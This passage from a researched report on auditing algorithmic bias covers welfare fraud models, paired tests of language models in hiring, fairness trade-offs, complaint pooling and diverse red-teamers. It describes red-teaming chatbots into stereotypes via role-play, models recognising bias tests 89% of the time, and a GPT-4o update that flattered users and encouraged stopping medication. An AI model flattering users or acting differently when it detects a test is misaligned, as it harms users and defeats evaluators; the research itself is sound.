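*Open Veins of AI Auditing* (Galdon Clavell and Magaard, 2026) describes a national child welfare model in an unnamed Latin American country. The model scored 3.9 million children to find those whose rights were at risk. Its label for risk was entry into a protection programme that separates children from their families. The developers chose this label because the model could predict it best, but it meant that children whom the authorities had overlooked counted as safe.

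Separation was rare, affecting about 3 children in 1,000. The system raised an alert for the top 5% of scores and caught 73% of the children who were separated. These figures imply that only about two of every 50 alerts concerned such a child. The other children flagged may still have needed help, but the label can't show whether they did. Indigenous children got higher scores even though the developers had left indigenous status out of the model.

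The auditors delivered their report in March 2020, but the institutions that commissioned it never published it. Outsiders have to rely on the auditors' summary, and the auditors don't know whether anyone fixed the model.

### Rotterdam's welfare model

Between 2017 and 2021, Rotterdam used a model to rank its roughly 30,000 welfare recipients by risk of fraud. The model used 315 pieces of information about each person, including caseworkers' comments on physical appearance. The city investigated about 1,000 of the highest-ranked people each year, sometimes with home visits.

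Lighthouse Reports, an investigative newsroom, spent nearly two years getting the material to test it. The reporters sent freedom of information requests across Europe and contacted dozens of cities, but only Rotterdam handed over both the code and the finished model. The city refused to release the training data on privacy grounds, but it sent charts summarising the data, and the file behind the charts accidentally included the actual records, without names.

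The reporters ran two tests. The first compared how often different groups scored in the top 10%. For the second, they made copies of the data that differed in one characteristic, for example listing everyone as a woman in one copy and as a man in the other, and scored both.

The two tests can produce quite different results. In the first, parents were about 1.7 times as common in the top 10% as in the data as a whole. In the second, giving everyone one child produced a ratio of only 1.09, so most of the gap came from other characteristics associated with being a parent. Language mattered more. People were 2.2 times as likely to get a high-risk score with all the measures of Dutch set to "poor" as with good Dutch. Women were 1.25 times as likely to get one as otherwise identical men.

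Lighthouse Reports could not compare error rates because it never learned which people had actually broken the rules. Its results show whom the model flagged, but they can't show whether those people were flagged wrongly. Even the city's own labels of rule-breakers would have been doubtful. About half the people in the training data were labeled rule-breakers, compared with 21% in a random sample, because some cases had come from anonymous tips and from investigations aimed at particular groups. The label also covered honest mistakes. Age was the model's most important input, but only 52 people in the data were under 27, where a representative sample would have had about 880.

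Rotterdam's code included a check for groups with too many high scores, but the city confirmed that it had not used that check. The city says it suspended the model in 2021 because similar internal checks found bias it couldn't remove. It gave the model to reporters after the suspension, so their audit explained the problem to the public but didn't stop the system.

### Changing only the name

The second Rotterdam test is a form of paired testing, in which two cases are identical except for a name or another sign of group membership. Economists developed the method to study human employers by sending them fictitious job applications under different names. A paired test doesn't need records of real people, and because the qualifications are identical, they can't explain a difference in results.

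In *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?*, Gao, Jiang and Yan (2026) applied the method to 14 language models. They took about 6,000 real American job adverts and invented four pairs of candidates for each. Both candidates in a pair had the same education, work history, age and gender, but one had a name common among Black Americans and the other a name common among White Americans. The model had to answer "yes" or "no" to offering a first interview.

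The oldest model, GPT-3.5-turbo from 2023, gave both candidates the same answer in 94% of 24,024 pairs. It chose only the White name in 953 pairs and only the Black name in 443. The difference of 510 pairs is a gap of 2.1 percentage points. Someone who tried only a few pairs would probably have noticed no gap, or might have concluded that the model favored Black names.

Of the 13 newer models, nine favoured Black names, by up to 3 points, and four had no clear gap. Gao and colleagues describe this as a reversal between generations of models. They may be right, but they tested only one model from the earlier generation.

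Later work found even less evidence of bias. In *The Audit Decides the Verdict*, Vohra and Ravikiran (2026) sent 40,726 requests about hiring, lending and medical triage to five newer models. None of their 36 planned comparisons showed a reliable effect of race or gender. When the researchers showed the models one profile under four names and later asked what the request had been for, the models identified a check for bias 89% of the time, so the researchers hid the comparison among candidates of varying quality. The advantage of being listed first was about as large as any demographic effect they measured.

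The result also depends on what the model has to decide. In *Before a Human Reads the Name*, Keita, Alhamadani and colleagues (2026) asked five mostly older models to estimate salaries for 2,484 résumés, each in male and female versions. Every model estimated higher salaries for the male versions, by 1% to 2.8%. In the experiment by Gao and colleagues, most newer models preferred women for interviews, so a company that tested only its interview decisions could miss a bias in pay. But the résumés in the salary study differed in wording as well as names. The male versions used adjectives such as "decisive" and the female versions used "empathetic", which caused a good part of the gap.

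More fundamentally, a paired test can't find a harm that reaches people through facts other than the one the test changes. The American health score did not use race, so changing only a patient's race would have left the score the same, and the model would have passed.

### Missing groups and closed records

Auditors can compare only groups they can identify from the records. Denmark's largest job portal stopped asking new users for their gender in 2021 so that recruiters could not take it into account. In *Human, Algorithm, or Both?*, Kaya and Bogers (2026) had to infer gender from first names to check the portal's AI shortlists for bias. They found that women were about 70% as likely as men to appear near the top. First names work well for inferring gender, but auditors have no similar way to infer disability or sexuality.

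Some groups are too small to measure, or missing altogether. The Barcelona data had only 285 records for non-binary candidates. It had none for people aged 55 and over, who make up 15.6% of the city's labour force, so there was no rate to compare for them. Other groups are missing because database designers don't think to record them. The Penn State entrant found that chatbots treat people with acne as less trustworthy, a bias that no welfare office could have found in its records.

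Outsiders also struggle to get data. Amnesty International tried to audit a welfare system in the Indian state of Telangana but had to give up because it could not get access, according to Galdon Clavell and Magaard. New York City requires annual bias audits of automated hiring tools. Research cited by Galdón-Clavell found that only 5% of 391 employers had posted an audit, and 96% of the posted audits reported passing ratios. The high pass rate means little because employers with bad results may not have posted them.

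Measuring outcomes doesn't always require access to millions of records. *Detecting, Characterizing, and Mitigating Implicit and Explicit Racial Biases* describes a method that identified cost as the biased label in health data from only 1,024 patients. But the method relied on comparing cost with better labels in the same data, and many offices have only one label.

### Why fairness measures conflict

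Even with perfect records, an auditor would have to choose a measure of fairness, because a system usually can't be fair by all of them. In the earlier formula, the false discovery rate depends on the share of a group with real errors, the share of those that the model catches, and the false positive rate. If the last two are the same for both groups but the share with real errors differs, the false discovery rate must differ too.

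Suppose 10% of group A and 20% of group B have real errors. The office can equalize any two of the three measures, but the third will then be unequal.

| What the office makes equal | Real errors caught (A, B) | False positive rate (A, B) | False discovery rate (A, B) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Errors caught and false positive rate | 70%, 70% | 10%, 10% | 56%, 36% |
| Errors caught and false discovery rate | 70%, 70% | 7.8%, 17.5% | 50%, 50% |
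| False positive rate and false discovery rate | 90%, 40% | 10%, 10% | 50%, 50% |

In the second row, a flag is equally likely to be correct in both groups, but an honest person in group B is more than twice as likely to be flagged as one in group A. In the third row, honest people in both groups are equally likely to be flagged, but the model misses most of the errors in group B. The conflict disappears only if the groups have equal rates of real errors or the model never flags an honest person. Better software can shrink the gaps, but it can't remove them all unless it is perfect.

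According to Lighthouse Reports, the news organisation ProPublica examined COMPAS, an American score for the risk of reoffending. ProPublica found that among defendants who did not reoffend, Black defendants were almost twice as likely as white defendants to have been labelled high-risk. A developer could accept such a finding and still show that a high score corresponds to the same risk of reoffending for both groups.

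Mathematics can't settle which measure to prefer. *The ethics of data mining in healthcare* treats this as a policy choice, since a missed case in intensive care is worse than one in routine screening. For a welfare investigation, the false positive rate seems the natural place to start, because it measures the risk that people who have done nothing wrong will be flagged. An office with very few investigators might reasonably care more about the false discovery rate.

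A difference in rates doesn't prove discrimination. Hilde Weerts, a researcher at Eindhoven University of Technology, studied measures of such differences for the Netherlands Institute for Human Rights. According to Cursor's *Fairness methods alone won’t fix algorithmic discrimination*, she concluded that these measures can show that a hiring algorithm selects more men, and how many more, but not whether there is a good reason for it.

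### Equal errors in a disputed system

A system can also pass an audit when people have good reason to reject it. The welfare office in the first example could close the gap in false positive rates by wrongly flagging another 45 people in group A, which would bring both groups to 15%. An auditor would correctly report equal rates, but the office would have 45 more honest people to investigate, and claimants who objected to being treated as suspects would be no better off.

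Audits can question a system's aims to some extent. Elzayn and colleagues, for example, asked which kind of unpaid tax the IRS should look for, which was more useful than another count of errors. But their simulation kept the number of audited claimants fixed, so it doesn't address whether the IRS should audit so many of them.

Amnesty International thinks the Dutch government might do better to stop using algorithms to detect fraud. Weerts partly agrees, but thinks a careful office could still use them well in some cases. However, the experts and upkeep are expensive, and Weerts suggests the money might be better spent on preventing fraud. An office could test that idea without knowing anyone's race or gender, by comparing what its investigations recover with what clearer forms and earlier reminders would save.

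## Can individuals notice unequal treatment?

Human testing and participatory design both depend on people noticing that something is wrong. Advocates of population audits doubt that anyone can notice a modest gap in error rates from their own experience, and simple probability mostly supports them.

### What one person is likely to see

The model in the invented welfare office wrongly flags 10% of honest applicants in group A and 15% in group B. Suppose a caseworker handles 20 honest applicants from each group and somehow knows that all 40 are honest. On average, the model will wrongly flag two of them in group A and three in group B, but chance can easily hide a difference of one. Group B has no more wrong flags than group A in about 41% of such samples, including the 23% in which it has fewer.

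Even a caseworker who saw more wrong flags in group B would have learned little about whether the model treats the groups unequally. A caseworker would see that pattern about 59% of the time at these rates, but also 39% of the time if the model wrongly flagged 10% of honest people in both groups.

By the usual standard, a test should have an 80% chance of detecting a real gap (its power) and a 5% chance of reporting one that doesn't exist. The number of honest people it needs from each group is roughly

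*n* = (1.960 + 0.842)² × (0.10 × 0.90 + 0.15 × 0.85) / (0.15 − 0.10)² ≈ 683

The constants 1.960 and 0.842 come from the normal distribution and correspond to the 5% significance level and 80% power. The office has 900 honest applicants in group A and 800 in group B, so its complete records would be enough to detect the gap if someone had checked every application. A caseworker's memory would not be enough, and a claimant usually knows only one case. Larger gaps can be detected with far fewer people. If the rates were 10% and 30%, about 59 honest people per group would be enough.

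Rare faults are also hard to see, because one person usually has too few conversations to encounter them. If a chatbot gives a harmful answer in one conversation out of 1,000, the chance of seeing none in *n* random conversations is 0.999ⁿ. This chance falls to 5% only after about 3,000 conversations. Someone who has 100 conversations has less than a one in ten chance of seeing a harmful answer.

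Testers can do far better because they don't choose their questions at random. Suppose all the harmful answers concern disability benefits, which come up in one conversation in 200 and get a harmful answer one time in five. A tester who suspects this topic and asks about it has a 95% chance of seeing the fault within 14 attempts. But the tester's failure rate of about 20% depends on what they chose to ask. To work out that ordinary users meet the fault once in 1,000 conversations, someone also has to know how often the topic comes up.

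The same goes for a search that finds nothing. If 3,000 randomly sampled conversations contain no harmful answer, a developer can be fairly confident that the rate of harmful answers is below one in 1,000, but 3,000 failed deliberate attempts show only that these testers found no fault where they looked.

### Looking at the training data

People might spot an unfair system earlier if they could see its training data. In *Racial Bias in AI Training Data* (2025), Cheng Chen, Eunchae Jang and S. Shyam Sundar tested this with 769 people in three online experiments. They built 12 versions of a prototype that reads emotions from faces, showed different versions to different participants, and asked them whether the system treated every racial group equally.

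The experiments covered two kinds of skewed data. In the first experiment, the happy faces were mostly white and the sad ones mostly Black. In the second, one race was missing, so participants might see only white faces for both emotions. The third experiment used five sets of pictures: happy white and sad Black faces, the reverse, only white faces, only Black faces, and a set in which race and emotion were unrelated. Most participants in the first two experiments were white, while the third had equal numbers of Black and white participants.

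Most people noticed no bias in any of the three experiments, according to Penn State. They generally suspected it only when the system performed worse for one group, for example by misreading Black people's emotions while reading white people's correctly. Chen says people who saw such results ignored the training data and judged by the results.

The researchers' question doesn't fully separate noticing a pattern in the training pictures from understanding its effect. A participant could have seen that all the sad faces were Black and still answered that the system treated everyone equally, because they didn't know that the pictures would affect its judgements. In either case, though, an agency that hopes to let the public check its training data wouldn't hear about the problem.

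The effect of seeing the system's mistakes is also less encouraging than it sounds, because participants could compare results for Black and white faces, and a welfare claimant can't make that kind of comparison. Penn State's example is also a system that failed for one group and worked well for the other, a much larger difference than 10% against 15%.

In the third experiment, Black participants were more likely than white participants to identify the bias, but often only when the unhappy faces were Black. Penn State doesn't report how large the difference between the two groups was. Black participants seem to have noticed an unflattering portrayal of their own group more readily than its absence, although a system trained only on white faces might well fail on Black ones.

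Telling people about the data has more effect than showing it to them, but mainly on their trust. In an experiment with 597 people, *Communicating and combating algorithmic bias* (2024) found that signs of racial diversity, either in the training data or among the people who labelled it, were associated with more trust and higher expectations of fairness. Those expectations can be wrong. Obermeyer and colleagues studied a health score that disadvantaged Black patients because of what it predicted, and adding more Black patients to its data would not have changed that.

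### Combining many reports

People often discover unequal treatment by comparing experiences with someone else, according to *Report algorithmic discrimination!*, an online complaint form run by the research and campaign group AlgorithmWatch. For example, a customer might learn that a friend got a cheaper insurance quote. But the insurer may have had a good reason, since two friends differ in many ways. A few hundred such complaints about the same insurer could be much more informative.

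Dai, Gradu and colleagues (2025), in *From Individual Experience to Collective Evidence*, developed a statistical test for such reports. An organiser collects reports about one system, such as complaints about a bank's loan decisions, along with each sender's sex, age and race. The organiser must also know each group's share of all applicants. The test checks for evidence that a group's share of the reports is more than β times its share of the applicants, where the organiser chooses β. For a group that makes up 20% of applicants, a β of 1.5 sets the threshold at 30% of the reports.

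Reports arrive one at a time, and the organiser wants to raise the alarm as soon as possible. An ordinary significance test is unsuitable because repeating it after every report gives the organiser many chances to mistake coincidence for a pattern. Dai and colleagues use sequential tests, which keep the risk of a false alarm below a chosen limit no matter how often the organiser checks.

One of their tests works like a bet against the claim that the group sends at most 30% of the reports. In a simplified version, a gambler starts with €1. Each report from the group multiplies the money by 1.35, and any other report multiplies it by 0.85. If the group sends exactly 30%, the average multiplier is 0.3 × 1.35 + 0.7 × 0.85 = 1, so the gambler can't expect to gain. The chance of ever reaching €10 is then at most one in ten, so reaching it is fairly good evidence against the claim.

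An organiser who tests many groups at once needs a stricter threshold. With 29 groups, each gambler has to reach €290 to keep the chance of any false alarm below 10%. If the group really sent half the reports, reaching €290 would take roughly 80 reports. The actual method also adjusts the size of the bets as reports come in.

The researchers tried three versions of the test on reports of myocarditis, an inflammation of the heart muscle, after COVID-19 vaccination. The reports came from VAERS, the American government's database of suspected vaccine side effects. With β set to 2, the betting test would have flagged men aged 18 to 29 on 23 March 2021, after 61 reports, and boys aged 12 to 17 on 8 May, after 241 reports. Doctors had already noticed cases, but studies confirming that young men were at highest risk came later.

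The result is impressive, but the researchers already knew which side effect to look for. A real organiser would have needed the doctors' early case reports to identify it. VAERS also receives mandatory reports from manufacturers and health professionals, so it depends less on patients' willingness to complain than a form for benefit claimants would.

The second trial used American mortgage applications from 2019, in which journalists at The Markup had found racial disparities. Dai and colleagues divided applicants at three large lenders into 115 groups by sex, race and age. They counted a refusal as harm if the applicant's debts were low relative to income. Nobody had sent reports, so they simulated them in three ways.

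| Who reports | Reports before first alarm (β = 1.2) | Harm in first flagged group (average = 1) | Reports before first alarm (β = 1.8) | Harm in first flagged group (average = 1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refused applicants, mostly those in good financial health | 638 | 1.70 | 16,425 | 1.98 |
| Everyone refused a loan | 519 | 1.65 | 9,977 | 1.89 |
| Refused applicants, mostly those in poor financial health | 403 | 1.65 | 4,629 | 1.76 |

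These are averages for the betting test over 100 random orderings of the reports. In one ordering, the slowest combination had still not raised an alarm after 40,000 reports. The groups the betting test flagged first suffered more of the harm than average, even when most reports came from people with weaker finances. A faster test did worse. With β at 1.6 and most reports again coming from people with weaker finances, the first group it flagged suffered on average only 5% more of the harm than the population as a whole.

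However, the measure of harm divides the number of financially healthy applicants the bank refused by the size of the whole group, much as the false positive share does. A group with many financially healthy applicants could therefore look badly treated even if each of them had an ordinary chance of a loan.

Both kinds of test also tend to detect harm to a large group sooner than equally severe harm to a small one. A large bank might eventually collect enough complaints from a small minority to detect the harm, but a small town's welfare office might never do so.

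### When one group complains more than another

The test can show that a group sends more than its share of reports. To conclude that the group suffers more harm, the organiser has to assume something about who reports. Dai and colleagues define the report-to-incidence ratio as the number of reports, including mistaken ones, per case of harm. A group's overrepresentation among reports equals its rate of harm multiplied by its report-to-incidence ratio, both measured relative to the average. If a group sends 1.75 times its share of reports and its ratio is at most 1.25 times the average, its rate of harm is at least 1.75 / 1.25 = 1.4 times the average.

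The invented office shows how much depends on that assumption. Its model wrongly flags 90 of 1,000 applicants in group A and 120 of 1,000 in group B.

| Share of wrongly flagged people who report (A, B) | Reports (A, B) | Group B's share of reports |
|---|---|---|
| 50%, 50% | 45, 60 | 57% |
| 60%, 30% | 54, 36 | 40% |
| 20%, 40% | 18, 48 | 73% |

In the second row, the worse-treated group appears to be better off, and in the third, the gap looks far larger than it is. People who depend on the office for their rent may well hesitate to complain about it, and they may be more common in one group than another. More reports would not help in either case, because they would come from the same unbalanced mix of people.

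The mortgage trial covers only part of this problem. In the simulations, willingness to report depended on people's finances, which differ between groups, but no group stayed silent because it distrusted the bank or feared the consequences. The organiser can't detect that kind of silence from the reports alone, but could contact a random sample of applicants, find out who was harmed, and ask those people whether they had complained.

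Underreporting is common. DutchNews.nl (2026) reports that only about one in ten people who experience discrimination in the Netherlands report it. Excluding one large cluster, Dutch anti-discrimination bureaus handled 10,954 complaints, up from 6,351 in 2023. Researchers attributed the increase partly to better-known reporting websites and partly to incidents during an election campaign. So complaints can rise sharply without a similar rise in discrimination.

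A very low number of complaints may be just as misleading. The NYC Department of Consumer and Worker Protection's *Automated Employment Decision Tools (AEDT)* page lets New Yorkers report employers who use automated hiring tools without the required bias audit. *NYC Local Law 144 Explained* (2026) reports two complaints between July 2023 and June 2025. When state auditors made 12 test calls to the city's helpline, staff sent three to the right department, eight to a state agency and one back to the employer. The State Comptroller called the city's enforcement "ineffective", partly because of how it handled complaints, according to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC's AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026).

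### Reporting schemes in use

In *Aggregated Individual Reporting for Post-Deployment Evaluation*, Dai, Raji and colleagues (2025) say they know of no public scheme in mainstream use that pools people's reports about an AI system. They distinguish pooling from merely collecting complaints. The American consumer finance regulator, for instance, passes each complaint to the bank, which has to respond. This may help the customer, but the regulator doesn't seem to have used the complaints to find and act on wider patterns. Academics who analysed the complaints together did find some.

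AlgorithmWatch launched its form for the public in May 2025. The organization promises to investigate the reports it receives and use the evidence to confront companies and politicians (AlgorithmWatch, *Algorithmic discrimination*, 2025). People can describe their experience in their own words and remain anonymous, which probably encourages some who would otherwise stay silent. But the form covers every kind of automated decision, so the reports can't be compared against a single population. The form is better suited to finding cases for investigation than to running Dai and colleagues' test.

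A large American hospital system came closer to pooling, although it was looking for mistakes rather than unequal treatment. Its doctors could comment on notes written by an AI scribe, software that listens to a consultation and drafts the medical record. Dai, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Patient Safety Risks from AI Scribes*, studied 50,123 consultations, 467 of which had written comments. They used software to group the comments by topic and set aside those unrelated to safety. The largest remaining group, with 72 comments, was about wrong drug names, doses and instructions.

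Only 55 of the 470 doctors wrote any comments, and one doctor wrote 151 of them. The second-largest cluster, about sleep medicine, appears to reflect one busy specialist. The scribe might be worse at sleep medicine than at other fields, or this doctor might be more willing to comment. A simple attempt to correct for heavy reporters failed. The researchers therefore treat the comments as signs that problems exist, without estimating how common they are.

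The doctors commented on fewer than 1% of consultations, but that doesn't show the other notes were fine, because they may have corrected errors without reporting them. *One note in three* (2026) checked 565 notes from three commercial scribes and found a verified failure in 28% to 97% of sampled notes, depending on what counted as a failure. That study covered different consultations and counted failures a busy doctor might ignore, so comparing the two figures doesn't show how often doctors report failures.

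Some projects avoid part of the problem by collecting ordinary outcomes as well as complaints. Dai, Raji and colleagues describe FairFare, which gathers pay data from ride-hail drivers. The drivers are still volunteers, but the data can include fair payments, and a driver who suspects low pay can compare it with what others earn. The project's figures helped drivers organise and led to legislation. Mozilla's RegretsReporter, a browser extension, collected YouTube recommendations that users regretted watching. The reports showed that people who didn't speak English fared worst, which no single viewer could have known.

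### What incident databases leave out

Public databases of AI incidents mostly collect news stories about many different systems. Mengesha, Owen and colleagues (2026), in *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring*, describe what has to happen before a harm enters one. The harm has to be detectable, somebody has to recognise AI as the cause, and a record has to survive and reach a person who reports it. The database then has to pick up the report, and the case has to fit its definition of an incident. A shocking answer from an American chatbot easily meets these conditions, but harm from a foreign credit model that penalises certain postcodes may meet none of them.

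Their case study on chatbots and self-harm shows how erratic the counts can be. They looked for conversations in which a chatbot encouraged self-harm or failed to discourage it, and estimated how many such conversations each database entry described. The total was two for 2024 and between 10,014 and 110,025 for 2025. The 2025 figure came from only 12 entries, because a single entry can describe a great many cases.

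Mengesha and colleagues recommend comparing trends in harm with trends in use, because a constant bias distorts a comparison over time less. If one victim in ten always reports, twice as many reports mean twice as much harm. This reasoning fails when publicity makes people more willing to report, as may have happened in the Netherlands. It also doesn't help compare two groups in the same year unless both are equally likely to report.

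Slow harms are especially likely to be missing from incident records. *Safe by Benchmark, Unsafe in Practice* (2026), a study of 1,331 incidents involving children, warns that dependency and subtle persuasion rarely produce a single event that anyone could report. Every account it collected comes from an adult third party, such as a journalist or a regulator. The scale in the MIT AI Incident Tracker's *Harm Taxonomy* rates one incident at a time, so it misses harms that build up over many events.

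New laws will fill only part of the gap. The EU's AI Act requires companies to report incidents, but Mengesha and colleagues note that nobody has to combine or publish the reports. Companies also can't report a difference in error rates that they have never measured. The Californian and New York laws cover only a few leading developers and the most catastrophic kinds of event.

### Harms one person can recognise

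People can tell from a single answer that a chatbot has called them a slur or said something false about them. If a chatbot invents a criminal record for a man, he may be the only user who can tell immediately that it is false. People often recognise a stereotype from one answer too, as the Singapore testers did with the prisoners' names. But some stereotypes appear only over many outputs. A picture of a male doctor is unobjectionable by itself, and the problem becomes visible only when, for example, a hundred pictures of doctors include no women.

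News of harms like these can also spread quickly. In April 2025, an update to GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's default model, made it flatter users and encourage some of them to stop taking their medication. Users posted examples online, other people repeated them, and OpenAI withdrew the update about a week later. Dai, Raji and colleagues suspect that the public reports worked because the behaviour affected nearly everyone and made entertaining posts. A fault that affects few people and is dull to read about could last much longer.

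A claimant who is wrongly flagged can recognise only part of the harm. She knows that she did nothing wrong and can object to the investigation, but the office could apologise, correct her file and keep flagging honest people in her group at a higher rate.

Sometimes people can test for unequal treatment themselves. The Bias-a-Thon entrants could ask a chatbot to choose between two people, and an insurance customer can change the postcode on an online form to see whether the price changes. But a claimant can't safely apply for benefits again under another name. Even if she could, she would learn about her own case, not how often the office wrongly flags other claimants.

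Unequal treatment is hardest to notice when people don't know that a computer influenced the decision. AlgorithmWatch gives the example of software that plans police patrols. Residents may see more officers on their street without learning why, and people on streets with fewer patrols have no reason to ask how patrols are assigned.

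## Does it matter who does the testing?

Some people may miss a harm even when it shows in a single answer. In the Penn State experiments, Black participants were more likely than white participants to notice training pictures that showed Black people as unhappy. This suggests that a company looking for harms to a group should hire testers from that group. Group members might be better than outsiders at provoking harmful answers, or they might judge the same answers differently. So far there is better evidence that they judge answers differently, and the difference is modest.

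### Matching judges to the target

In *STAR*, Weidinger, Mellor and colleagues (2024) tested both possibilities on a company's chatbot. 225 red teamers in the United States held 8,360 conversations with it. A computer assembled the instructions for each conversation, including which rule to make the chatbot break, how hard to push and what kind of user to imitate. For hate speech and stereotypes, the instructions also named a target, such as Black women. Members of the target group carried out half of these attacks, and outsiders the rest.

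Group members got the chatbot to break the intended rule in 26% of attempts and outsiders in 29%, a difference that could easily be due to chance. People who knew a prejudice from experience were not clearly better at getting the chatbot to express it.

To judge the conversations, two annotators read each one, rated on a four-point scale whether the chatbot had broken the rule, and explained their rating. Both annotators usually belonged to the group being attacked, but the researchers also gave some conversations to outsiders for comparison.

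| Conversations judged to break the rule | Members of the target group | Outsiders |
|---|---|---|
| Hate speech | 50% | 40–41% |
| Stereotypes | 44% | 41% |
| Both together | 45% | 38–39% |

The combined gap is statistically clear, but when the two rules are taken separately, only hate speech shows a clear gap. One sentence in the paper gives 30% as the outsiders' combined figure, which would double the gap, but the paper's tables contradict it. Only 17% of the conversations had both kinds of annotator, so the comparison is mostly between different conversations.

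Annotators who belonged to the group also objected more often than outsiders to indirect references and "positive" stereotypes, and they were less willing to excuse an answer that came with a disclaimer. But outsiders appeared stricter when the chatbot let a user's prejudiced remark pass without comment, so a panel of only group members might miss some problems too.

A higher share of flags doesn't prove that the extra flags are right. Weidinger and colleagues argue that the people under attack know the insults best and have the strongest claim to decide what is offensive. This argument is convincing for hate speech, but for rules about medical advice, the project used medical professionals instead.

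When two annotators' ratings were at least two steps apart, an arbitrator read the conversation and both explanations, then gave a rating and reasons. Some disputes were over what counts as promoting a stereotype. For example, one annotator defended a story about two Asian girls who face prejudice because the girls overcome it. The arbitrators usually agreed with something on both sides. Like the annotators, they came from the target group, whereas the tie-breaker in *DisaBench* had no disability. The researchers kept all three ratings, so anyone using the data can still see the losing view.

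### How much a rater's group predicts

Rastogi, Teh and colleagues (2025), in *Whose View of Safety?*, looked for differences between 30 groups of raters, defined by gender, age and ethnicity. After excluding careless raters, they had judgements from 637 people on 1,000 AI-generated images, with 20 to 30 of the groups represented for each image. Compared with a white rater, a Black rater had a 57% chance of giving the higher score for harm, where 50% would mean no difference. The figure was 55% for women compared with men and 50.3% for the youngest raters compared with the oldest. The researchers had favoured images that earlier raters disagreed about, so the gaps may be smaller for ordinary images.

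Raters also judged how harmful other people would find each image, and on this question the gaps shrank to 53% for ethnicity and 52% for gender. *Just a strange pic* (2025) warns that raters from different groups may have been imagining different "others", so these judgments may not be more neutral.

A rater's background poorly predicts how that person will rate a text. In *The Anatomy of Socio-Demographics in Pluralistic Offensiveness Modeling*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) examined three collections of ratings of offensive text. No single trait, such as race or age, explained more than 6.2% of the variation among people's ratings of the same item. Overall, pairs of raters agreed 63% to 71% of the time, and pairs from the same group agreed at most 3.1 percentage points more often than pairs from different groups.

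Small group differences can still matter when many people's ratings are combined. Wang and colleagues treat a judgement as the sum of how people in general see the text, how the rater's background shifts that view, and everything personal to the rater. Averaging *n* independent raters from one group divides the variance of the personal part by *n* but leaves the group's shift unchanged. So a company that adds one Black tester to a team of five will learn mostly what that tester thinks, but with 50 Black testers it could detect a pattern across the group.

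Testers' experience may matter more than their demographic categories. In *PluriHarms* (Li, Mire and colleagues, 2026), 100 people rated the harmfulness of 150 requests to an AI system. People who had experienced more abuse online gave higher ratings, while race or ethnicity did not predict ratings by itself. All the measured traits together, including values and empathy, explained only about 2% of the variation in ratings, or 7% with combinations of traits included. But the requests ranged from harmless to terrible, which left less variation for the raters' traits to explain. The requests also covered subjects such as crime and self-harm, and raters' group membership probably matters more when a request targets their group.

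Some disagreement among raters is unrelated to their identities. *Beyond Consensus* (2026), a survey of this research, cites a finding that raters give inconsistent answers about a quarter of the time.

People in the same group also disagree with each other. Rastogi and colleagues divided the agreement within each group by its agreement with outsiders, so a ratio above 1 means members agree more with each other than with outsiders. The ratio was 1.12 for Black raters and almost 1.4 for the youngest of them, but it was close to 1 for most broad groups, including women (1.04) and East Asians (0.98). A developer who consults one East Asian tester therefore has little reason to think other East Asian testers would say the same.

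### What an average hides

Companies often collect three to five ratings of an answer and average them. Suppose ten people rate a picture from 1 (harmless) to 5 (completely harmful), and the company removes anything with an average of 3 or more. Two of the raters belong to the group the picture mocks, and both give it 5. The other eight see little wrong with it and give it 2. The average is (2 × 5 + 8 × 2) / 10 = 2.6, so the picture stays. With these scores, the group would have to make up at least a third of the raters to get the picture removed, or more than half if the company used a majority vote.

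Rastogi and colleagues simulated this problem with their real ratings. They repeatedly drew five ratings from one ethnic group and five from everyone else, then compared the averages. In a set of 450 images chosen for possible bias and disagreement, South Asian, Latino and Black raters would each probably have flagged 24 to 28 images, or about one in 17, that the remaining raters passed.

An obvious remedy, averaging each group separately and investigating whenever one objects, produces false alarms. Suppose there are 30 groups of five, and each rater has a 20% chance of marking a harmless picture as harmful by mistake. There is about a 6% chance that a majority of any one group makes this mistake, but an 83% chance that it happens in at least one group. Someone then has to work out which objections are real, and written reasons like those in *STAR* would help more than a score.

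Recruiting a diverse crowd doesn't help much if a majority vote then decides each verdict. In *DICES Dataset* (Aroyo, Taylor and colleagues, 2023), 123 Americans from varied backgrounds judged the same 350 chatbot conversations, and the researchers discarded the ratings of 19 careless participants. Company safety experts judged the conversations too. In 30% of the conversations, the experts said "unsafe" and the crowd's majority said "safe". The reverse happened in only 4%. The experts write the company's rating guidelines, so they may have been applying rules that ordinary people don't share.

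The later image study found nearly the opposite for bias. Raters trained in company policy missed many images that the diverse raters considered harmful. This may be partly due to how the researchers combined the ratings. They took the higher of each person's two scores, one for harm to themselves and one for harm to others, and then used the most common of these higher scores.

### Koreans test chatbots for a prejudice against themselves

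Kim, Lim and colleagues (2026), in *Dark and Bright Side of Participatory Red-Teaming with Targets of Stereotyping*, studied how testers are affected when they try to make an AI system produce stereotypes about their own group. The 20 testers were students and graduates of universities outside the Seoul area, which Koreans disparagingly call *jibangdae*. The stereotype that graduates of these universities are less able can affect hiring, friendships and marriage, and many people think it fair because they believe university places depend only on effort.

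The researchers asked the 117 applicants about painful experiences of the stereotype, to make sure that it mattered to the people they chose. They also screened applicants for symptoms of trauma and turned away seven who were at risk. Each of the 20 participants then had 45 minutes to make a chatbot, usually ChatGPT, produce prejudice about regional universities.

The researchers supplied general templates, which participants filled with scenes from their own lives. One private tutor had heard that parents in a certain area wanted only tutors from prestigious universities. The tutor asked ChatGPT to play a parent who interviews a graduate of a regional university and then mocks the graduate to a friend. ChatGPT added on its own that the candidate looked shabby and lacked confidence. Other participants wrote about job interviews, blind dates and relatives who sneer at a family meal. When an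 answer hurt in a familiar way, they asked more about the same thing.

Participants judged 52 of the 82 attacks successful. This overstates the bias, because many prompts openly asked for a bigoted character, and a chatbot that plays one on request isn't necessarily prejudiced. The 17 cases in which a chatbot added a prejudice that nobody had supplied are better evidence. Participants also objected when a chatbot treated discrimination as a fact of life and advised them to overcome it through their own efforts, which someone from a prestigious university might have considered sensible careers advice.

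The participants answered questionnaires before and after the task. The effect size below is the average change divided by the standard deviation of the changes, so 1 means the average change was as large as the typical spread in changes between people.

| Measure | Change after the task | Effect size |
|---|---|---|
| Distress | Rose | 1.08 |
| Negative mood | Rose | 1.00 |
| Awareness of the stigma | Rose | 0.71 |
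| Esteem for their group | Fell | 0.47 |
| Individual self-esteem | No clear change | 0.27 |
| Positive mood | No clear change | 0.08 |

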